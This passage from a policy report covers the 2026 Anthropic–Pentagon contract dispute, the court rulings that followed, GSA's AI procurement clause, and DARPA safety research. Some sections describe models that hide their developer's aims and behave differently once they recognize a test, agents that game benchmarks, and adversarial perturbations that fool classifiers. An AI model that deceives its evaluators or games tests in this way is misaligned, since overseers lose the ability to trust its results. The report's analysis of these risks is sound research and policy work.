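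Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

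On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for payroll.

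Michael finished a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The order also led civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and GSA, to cut off Claude. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, though it made that estimate in support of its own lawsuit.

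### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. By OpenAI's published account, the agreement allows use for all lawful purposes but contains language on the two subjects that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

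The contract's weapons restriction applies only where law or policy already requires human control. It therefore adds almost nothing to the limits already set by law and policy, unless it also locks in the policies in force at signing, as OpenAI says it does. If OpenAI is right, a later defense secretary could loosen Directive 3000.09 for other suppliers' models but not for OpenAI's.

The surveillance language first published required private information to be handled in compliance with existing legal authorities, such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. After criticism, OpenAI announced an additional term in early March barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". If that phrase does not limit the ban, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic. If it does, the Pentagon may still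 be able to conduct surveillance that the law allows.

OpenAI also kept a technical role by running its own safety software. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but his company had just lost the business to OpenAI. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited more than OpenAI's contract does, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. OpenAI's software might catch a forbidden use.

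Google's Gemini is also going onto classified networks, according to MeriTalk. If officials carried out the January order, Google's contract contains the same clause. A year earlier, Google had dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons, so it had less reason to object.

### Who should set the limits

The government's first argument is about democratic authority. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws that govern surveillance and war, and courts and inspectors can hold officials to those laws. Anthropic's executives are unelected, and Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. If each supplier could forbid lawful missions, military policy would depend partly on which company had the best model that year. A supplier with views opposite to Anthropic's could impose its views too.

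Officials also worried that Anthropic's limits would be impractical in military operations. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander defending a ship against a missile ten seconds away would not have time to call. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" are also imprecise, and planners need to know before an operation whether a tool will be available.

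Michael's memo also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the February measures that the company did not object to that use.

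Dependence on one supplier made the risk worse. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes Michael as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Replacing a model on classified systems takes months. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) draws the distinction well, arguing that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful uses of a critical technology it has agreed to supply.

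Anthropic argues that labor costs used to limit surveillance, so lawmakers never had to write that limit into law. If an analyst needs one hour to compile a profile, ten million profiles take ten million hours, or about 5,000 years of full-time work. No agency would attempt it. A model could do the work in days, using the same records under the same law. "Any lawful use" would then permit a form of surveillance that Congress has never considered, until Congress acted.

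The argument about weapons concerns safety. A developer has seen its model fail in testing and may know about faults that a customer does not. Suppliers of other products routinely refuse to approve uses they think are unsafe. An aircraft maker, for example, can set a maximum load without claiming authority over military operations. Anthropic also offered to leave, so the Pentagon could have obtained an unrestricted model from another company.

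Each side's case has a weak point. The "any lawful use" clause relies on laws that Congress can take years to update for a new technology, and in the meantime "lawful" often means whatever the executive branch's own lawyers conclude. Anthropic's judgment about surveillance is political as well as technical, and the public cannot vote on it. Its objection to autonomous weapons is easier to defend as an engineering judgment, but an objection on those grounds should weaken as models become more reliable.

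Democratic authority is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its terms and to buy elsewhere if a vendor refuses. It is a much weaker reason to forbid other companies, such as a boot manufacturer, to use Claude. The lawsuits are mostly about the difference between refusing to buy a vendor's product and stopping other companies from using it.

### The injunction and the August ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive military systems. Federal district courts hear challenges to its use. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review exclusions under it.

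The section 3252 case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to court filings described in PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

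Lin made most of the relief permanent on August 27. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that these words describe covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term.

The technical evidence had also weakened the government's case. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut down the copies on the department's systems. The government did not dispute this but argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the department tests every new model and decides when to deploy it, and that it had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

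Lin found three further violations:

- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Lin relied on the officials' own words, including Hegseth's reference to "a master class in arrogance" and the memo's complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no notice of the evidence and no chance to answer it before the government acted.
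- **Procedure.** The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's letters to Congress contained no such discussion. Department rules also require the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it instead.

The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Lin also treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor.

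### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the second case, however, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court control over military technology during a war. The war with Iran had begun the day after Trump's order, and the department was reportedly still using Claude in its targeting software.

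At oral argument on May 19, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas answered the point about static models by saying that AI would be "totally different" in three months. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

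Katsas and Rao ruled for the government on September 25, with Henderson dissenting. The table compares this ruling with Lin's.

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Is a hostile motive needed? | Yes; the law targets covert, hostile acts | No |
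| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was notice required beforehand? | Yes | No, because the need to move quickly justified notice afterward |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, 2–1 |

The different wording explains part of the conflict. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. On that reading, a developer that trains limits into each new version of its model manipulates the product to deny a function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the test depends on what the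 company does, not why.

Henderson took "manipulate" to mean something deceptive because the statute lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The majority's reading could cover ordinary license terms. For example, a mapping company whose license allows 500 users also declines to grant a function to the 501st. The secretary would still have to find a national security risk and rule out less intrusive measures, but the majority was lenient on the second requirement, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned that the decision creates uncertainty for any commercial firm that works with the military.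 CCIA has an interest in the outcome, but Henderson had reached a similar conclusion.

The two courts also disagreed about motive, which the statutes cannot explain. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, since he tied the threat to one contract term and a deadline. The ban on unrelated business supports Lin's, because it did nothing to secure the term or protect a military system. The department may have had both motives, dropping Claude because Anthropic refused the term and going much further out of anger at the publicity.

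### Trust in a model that nobody can fully test

Part of the government's argument would apply even if Anthropic had signed the clause. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. They also argued that, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future version.

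This is the alignment concern that a model will follow its developer's aims instead of its user's and hide this during tests. Lin was probably too confident that the department's testing would resolve it, because a model that recognizes a test can pass and then behave differently in use. But the concern applies to every developer, including those that accept the "any lawful use" clause. The clause gives the Pentagon a legal right to an unrestricted model but no way to check that it has received one.

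### The Pentagon's position since

The department has continued to remove Claude. MeriTalk reported that Michael described the move to other suppliers as about two-thirds complete in June, with a September 29 deadline for the department and its contractors. Despite a ruling by Lin, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin's rulings did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, so it could legally remain in place. After the September decision, Hegseth wrote on X that the appeals court had "confirmed" the label, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

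Other parts of the government have been more willing to work with Anthropic. Lin's order cites news reports from April that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on Mythos. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. An agency could want Mythos for finding software flaws and still not trust Claude in a weapon, but the government offered no evidence that it had made that distinction.

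Both rulings stood as of late September. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but civilian agencies may use it, and military contractors may use it in unrelated business. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would take it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

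Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to ask for "any lawful use" or to buy from someone else if a vendor says no. Neither decided whether the two uses Anthropic refused would be lawful, which determines how much the clause permits. Because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, no court has ruled on whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without its restrictions.

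For now, the September decision makes it riskier for vendors to refuse the clause. A vendor that refuses may lose the sale, and the secretary can also exclude its product from other contractors' work for the department. The law firm Holland & Knight had already predicted in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that willingness to support unrestricted lawful uses could help decide who wins contracts. It suggested that companies might need "a bifurcated product strategy", with one version of a product for the military and another for everyone else.

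## How the Pentagon's contract language reached civilian purchasing

On March 6, 2026, eight weeks after Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for military contracts, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for civilian contracts. GSA withdrew the most sweeping terms in June. The version in force since October 19 appears to leave more room for developers' usage policies than the Pentagon's clause does, so the military's language appeared in civilian purchasing mainly in the draft terms.

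### Why a GSA clause travels far

Under GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a company settles prices and terms with GSA once, and other agencies can then place orders without negotiating from scratch. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the schedule among the governmentwide contracts in which GSA intended to include its AI clause. GSA revises the schedule's standard terms in batches and planned to add the clause on November 6.

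Such a clause can reach companies that have never sold anything to the military, or directly to any government. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through the schedule. The tool runs on another developer's model, which the seller uses under online terms it cannot negotiate. The March draft would have made the seller responsible for the developer's compliance. The seller would have had to win concessions from the developer, switch models or give up the sale. With enough sellers in that position, the developer would have had a commercial reason to change its terms for everyone.

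Civilian agencies and military offices both order from the GSA schedule, and federal law lets state and local governments use it to buy information technology. The March draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA, so the license as written would have covered a city police department.

### The draft of March 6

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, contained three provisions that together would have removed most contractual limits on use:

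- The contractor granted an irrevocable license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract.
- The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies".
- If a vendor's policies or commercial terms conflicted with the clause, "this clause controls".

Baker Botts summed up the effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden". However, the draft allowed an agency and a vendor to revise the license for a particular order if both agreed, although the agency had no duty to agree. The ban on refusals also did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

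The March draft's exception for retraining would have given developers a reason to build their limits into the model itself, where customers find them harder to inspect. Justice Department lawyers complained of that kind of opacity when they defended the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Suppose an agency lawfully wants to search individuals' social media posts for disability claimants who secretly work, but a developer does not want its model to do such monitoring. Under the draft, the developer could have trained the model to decline the requests but could not have used separate software to block them.

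### The retreat in June

The revised draft of June 17 narrowed the license. The government's use was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The license covered only the model's commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also dropped the March wording related to safety guardrails, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

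If the disability agency had bought the model to summarize medical records, the March license would have let it start searching social media with the model the next day, while the June license would have required a contract or order that covered the search.

Crowell & Moring notes that the March draft had met "substantial pushback from industry". Part of the complaint was that GSA had departed from its usual practice. The government typically gets only the rights in a vendor's standard commercial license when it buys through the schedule, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. Judge Lin's injunction in favor of Anthropic also came between the two drafts, on March 26, and may have made GSA more cautious.

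### What the clause in force requires

The table compares the three versions on the points that matter most for developers' safety terms.

| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | In force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Those in which the government buys a language model, or a product that materially relies on one, and its data passes through the model |
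| Permitted use | "any lawful Government purpose" | "specific purposes and scope of work" | Probably as in June |
| Conflict with vendor's terms | "this clause controls" | Clause still overrides them | Clause takes precedence |
| Neutrality | "neutral, nonpartisan tool" | "unbiased AI principles" | "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | "at any time" |

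The October clause takes precedence over "any conflicting contractor policies, requirements, terms of service" and other commercial agreements, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A usage policy therefore gives way only where the clause grants or requires something the policy forbids. The March license allowed every lawful use, so it conflicted with any policy that forbade one. Will's FedScoop report on the changes GSA made after June does not list a broader license, so the June limit very probably survives. If so, a developer's ban on surveillance does not conflict with an order for summarizing medical records. It would conflict only if an agency ordered a model for surveillance, or described the work so broadly that it included surveillance.

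The October clause also treats guardrails as something the government may want to keep. It requires a contractor to notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. This is nearly the opposite of the Pentagon's complaint that developers' limits were too strong. But *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so an agency may learn of it only after its staff have used the altered model.

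Other terms give civilian agencies some of the testing rights that would be familiar to the Pentagon's test office. Agencies can run their own automated benchmarks on the same system their staff use. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor update. AI agents must produce a summary of their recorded actions, which could reveal that an agent closed repair requests without any repairs being made. The summary is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so it would be less useful for finding out why the agent closed them.

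Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's term, is again selling to civilian agencies through GSA. On October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its governmentwide agreement with the company (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Agencies get 40 percent off usage-based prices for Claude with no minimum purchase. The deal does not show how the clause and Anthropic's two limits would interact in a particular purchase, but those limits did not stop GSA from buying.

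### Who objected, and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The objections Will described were more about responsibility, open models and neutrality than about usage policies, because GSA had already withdrawn the license that threatened those policies.

Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's system does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no independent authority to impose a government-wide rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) likewise argued that contractors cannot control the models they resell. Nvidia objected from the model developer's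 side, arguing that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never see government data and so cannot protect it. It said that holding such companies responsible anyway would shut their openly published models out of federal work.

Trade associations asked for more limited changes. PSC (2026), which represents government service contractors, welcomed the narrower license but wanted GSA to phase the clause in. ACT (2026) warned of the burden on small technology companies. BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to apply the clause to fewer of the companies that supply or run models. All three represent firms that want fewer duties, so their warnings about lost sales deserve some skepticism. Their point about control is stronger, because a reseller cannot change how a developer trains its model.

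The civil liberties groups Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), EPIC, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected to the "unbiased AI principles". According to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT feared that officials could use even the softer October wording to push vendors toward a political agenda, but thought the final version left much less room for this.

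GSA made several concessions:

- Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data.
- Fully open models and open-source components no longer inherit the rules on foreign control, though models that publish only their weights still do.
- A contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system stops at 25 percent of the order.
- The list of "unbiased AI principles" is gone, although contractors must still supply related documents on request.

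Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the clause, but GSA did not. GSA also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase whose meaning EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, could not determine. It can also test for bias, truthfulness and safety, which McSherry agreed the government should examine.

### Transfer from defense or a common White House policy

The timing is consistent with influence from the Pentagon. Defense officials had demanded "all lawful uses" from Anthropic since fall 2025, and Hegseth signed his strategy on January 9, 2026. GSA's draft appeared one week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, from Burr & Forman, presents the dispute as the draft's background. But the March draft's heading is dated February 2026, so GSA had probably begun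 writing before Hegseth's ultimatum in late February. Alston & Bird dates the first version to January, although other law firms date it to March. If a January version existed and already contained the broad license, GSA may have written it before Hegseth signed the strategy.

The phrase "lawful Government purpose" is limited evidence that the GSA clause drew on the Pentagon's language, because the phrase is older than the dispute with Anthropic. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects it to the condition Anthropic rejected, but a 2016 National Archives rule on sensitive unclassified information defines it, and contracting lawyers use that rule routinely. The ban on refusals under "discretionary policies" is stronger evidence. Its wording differs from that of Hegseth's strategy, but it has the same unusual aim of stopping a developer's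 usage policy from limiting a lawful use.

Most of GSA's draft has civilian sources. It cites two OMB memos from April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, and a July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI. It does not cite the Pentagon. Like M-25-22, the draft addresses data ownership, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. Its demand for a "neutral, nonpartisan" model comes almost word for word from the executive order, which OMB told agencies how to apply in December 2025. Hegseth's ban on ideological "tuning" pursues the same policy, so the Pentagon's and GSA's positions on neutrality probably had a common source.

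GSA had also overridden vendors' terms before. A 2018 rule in the Federal Register gave GSA's list of unenforceable terms precedence over commercial agreements. Under clause *552.212-4*, for example, an official who clicks "I agree" does not bind the government to pay a vendor's future legal costs, because agencies may not promise money that Congress has not provided. The method was therefore civilian, but the March draft extended it from terms that an agency could not lawfully accept to limits that an agency merely found inconvenient.

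These sources don't account for the broad license or the ban on refusals. M-25-22 includes neither, and OMB's December guidance directs agencies to obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, not to cancel it. Without the Pentagon's example, GSA would probably still have written a clause on data, American suppliers and neutrality, but accepted vendors' usage limits as it normally did.

Alternatively, the White House may have given the Pentagon and GSA the same instruction. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the draft as part of a broader administration effort to change AI purchasing. The June revision is evidence against a firm instruction on lawful use, because GSA gave up the broad license but kept the "unbiased AI principles", which the president had ordered. GSA also replaced a flat ban on foreign AI with a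 duty to "maximize" American models, the verb that M-25-22 uses. Both changes brought the draft closer to GSA's civilian sources.

The most likely explanation is that a shared White House policy accounts for most of the clause, while the broad license and the ban on refusals came from the Pentagon's campaign, either directly or through officials who followed it. No official has confirmed this. GSA's spokesperson credited "stakeholder feedback" for the October changes but did not explain where the March terms came from.

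### Purchases that leave no lessons behind

The Pentagon and GSA were not well placed to learn from each other's contracts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) drew on 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. It found that the four agencies did not systematically collect lessons, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. Officials said their policies did not require them to, so they were not ready to contribute to the shared repository. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, and GAO lists all four recommendations as open. GAO chose these agencies partly because their AI purchasing was relatively mature, so less experienced agencies are unlikely to do better.

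In March the Pentagon's contract term was too new to have much of a record, and its best-known result was a lawsuit. GSA therefore seems more likely to have copied the term in its first draft, or followed the same instruction as the Pentagon, than to have learned from the Pentagon's experience. Vendors and advocates prompted the correction by explaining in public comments what the terms would do.

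The Pentagon could now learn from civilian purchasing. It wants new models within 30 days of their release, while GSA's clause asks vendors for at least 30 days to compare a major new version with the old one. Civilian buyers will learn whether that is enough time, how often vendors report weakened guardrails, and whether government benchmarks catch faults that vendors missed. Unless agencies record what they learn, companies that sell to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies will know more than either about which terms work.

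## Arguments that defense leadership helped

The Pentagon's contract terms did little for civilian purchasing, but the case that defense leadership helped AI safety rests mostly on other grounds. It has four premises:

1. The Pentagon wrote norms at a time when Congress had passed no general law on AI.
2. The military knows how to test systems whose failure can kill people.
3. Defense money paid for safety research that others neglected.
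4. Published principles made engineers and companies willing to work with the military under stated limits.

Each premise describes a separate way of helping, so one can fail without bringing down the others.

### Norms without a general law

One argument for defense leadership is that the Pentagon could give orders and was right not to wait for Congress. No general federal AI law was in force when it issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 or adopted its AI principles in 2020. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which followed in January 2021, mostly organized research. According to the House Science Committee (2026), it told the White House science office to coordinate a national AI effort and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund AI research and education. In August 2026, lawmakers were still calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc", as Tucker (2026) reported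 in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 gave senior officials specific duties on weapons more than six years before the OECD published its AI principles. The OECD and companies such as Google did publish principles before the Pentagon published its own, so there was no shortage of ideas by 2020. But those principles did not require American officials to do anything, because the OECD's are not legally binding and Google's applied only to Google.

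The case that defense leadership helped is much weaker outside the Defense Department. The five principles the Pentagon had adopted gave no added protection to a hospital that bought diagnostic software in 2021. Civilians benefited later, and mostly through wording, chiefly the deactivation clause that reached NIST's framework through Executive Order 13960.

### Testing where failure kills

Military engineers developed some of the main methods for managing dangerous technology. A 1949 military procedure introduced failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list every way a part can fail and trace the consequences. Car makers later adopted the method. After accidents with ballistic missiles in the early 1960s, the Air Force began requiring safety analysis during design, and in 1969 the Pentagon issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882. Engineers who follow the standard rate each hazard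 by severity and likelihood. The higher the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

These methods reached civilian industry because they worked for brakes and engines as well as missiles. The objection is that they suit machines with fixed tasks, while a general-purpose model may do things nobody listed in advance.

MIL-STD-882 partly addresses the problem of setting safety requirements for a language model whose tasks can't all be predicted. Its 2012 edition grades software by how much control it has, as well as by the harm it could do. Software that only gives an operator information needs less rigorous checks than software that controls dangerous equipment with no chance for a person to step in. If an office applied the same idea to language models, an assistant that drafts repair orders would need modest checks, and an agent that can release aircraft for flight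 would need extensive ones.

The grading helps engineers decide how much effort to spend, but not which test would expose a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda for universities from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, acknowledges that results from today's static benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance" and that capable agents can game them. DARPA has good reason to speak well of military testing, so it is unlikely to exaggerate this weakness.

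DARPA's agenda proposes tests that disturb the agent's surroundings while it works, and red teams that look for deception and drifting goals. The results would form part of an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the supply office's agent, the case might combine test scores, evidence about the model's internal workings, logs of its actions, and proof that it cannot alter the inspection records. Anthropic's risk report has a similar structure. The military can offer habits such as starting from the worst outcome and keeping testers independent of developers. It does not have a finished test for alignment, and since 2025 it has had fewer independent testers.

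### DARPA's research on explanation and assurance

DARPA has funded several programs on problems that matter for AI safety.

| Program | Dates | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 2017–2021 | Users cannot tell why a system reached a decision |
| Assured Autonomy | Announced 2017 | Engineers cannot guarantee the safety of vehicles that contain learned components |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | Announced 2019, ending in fiscal 2024 | Adversaries can fool a system with altered inputs |
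| CLARA | Proposals due April 2026 | Learned systems lack the guarantees of rule-based ones |
| AI Forge | Announced June 2026 | Interpretability, control and resistance to attack |

DARPA conceived the XAI program in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. At the time, the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, tended to be the hardest to explain, while simple decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. The program's teams tried to build models that were both accurate and explainable, designed ways to present explanations, and studied how people used them.

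The program considered civilian uses from the start. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha listed transportation, medicine and finance alongside defense as fields where AI could not explain its decisions. The call for proposals, as quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, promised software toolkits that others could develop for "defense or commercial applications". But the Pentagon also had a practical military motive. The Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a project summary on its test office's website, warned that autonomous systems would be less effective if they could not explain themselves.

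User studies in DARPA's XAI program found that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, which is when a supervisor needs them. But an explanation can persuade a user without describing what happened inside the model, and this central problem was still unsolved five years after XAI ended. DARPA's 2026 agenda warns that automated methods may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and that interpretability methods still do not scale.

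Assured Autonomy dealt with machines, such as aircraft, that use neural networks to steer. In one test case, Boeing supplied a network that used camera images to estimate a taxiing plane's distance from the runway's centerline. Researchers developed ways to prove limits on what such a network could output, and monitors that detected unfamiliar conditions during operation. A monitor could then switch control to a simpler backup that engineers understood better. This approach works when failure can be measured, as with meters from the centerline, but there is no such measure for deceiving a user.

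CLARA continues this work by combining machine learning with rule-based reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists medical decisions and supply chains as example uses, so any results could also help civilians.

### Why random tests miss an attack

DARPA (2019) introduced GARD as a response to an "acute safety challenge". Its example was a self-driving car whose software misread an altered stop sign as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. A simplified classifier shows why small changes can have such a large effect.

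Suppose the classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It reports a tank if the total is above zero, and a particular tank scores 1. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by just 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the score:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

The score falls from 1 to −1, so the tank no longer appears in the report. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its typical effect is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, a hundred times smaller than the drop of 2. Testers could try thousands of noisy images without seeing a failure that an attacker can cause every time.

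Physical attacks can also fool AI systems. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that a specially designed sticker might make a system mistake a tank for a school bus.

GARD paid teams to build defenses and better ways of testing them. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team in a four-year, multimillion-dollar project. Better testing was badly needed. In 2018 three civilian researchers, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, had completely broken six of nine newly published defenses and partly broken a seventh. GARD's public testbed, Armory, let researchers try their defenses against known attacks under repeatable conditions, according to DARPA (2021). Armory used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that others had started outside the program and that GARD improved.

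DARPA gave GARD's tools to the CDAO and released open-source versions, and some of its new algorithms came from work with Google researchers. This gave civilians access to the work, but it does not show how many companies made their products safer as a result. GARD also did not solve the problem of making AI resistant to attack, which is again one of AI Forge's three areas of research.

GARD's funding was small beside DARPA's general spending on AI. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. DARPA's wider AI Next campaign had invested more than $2 billion since 2018. That averages roughly 30 times GARD's final-year request per year, though most of it should not count as safety research. A successor, AI Forward, had trustworthy AI as its stated aim, but the $310 million figure for fiscal 2025 was only a budget request.

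### Alignment on a Pentagon research agenda

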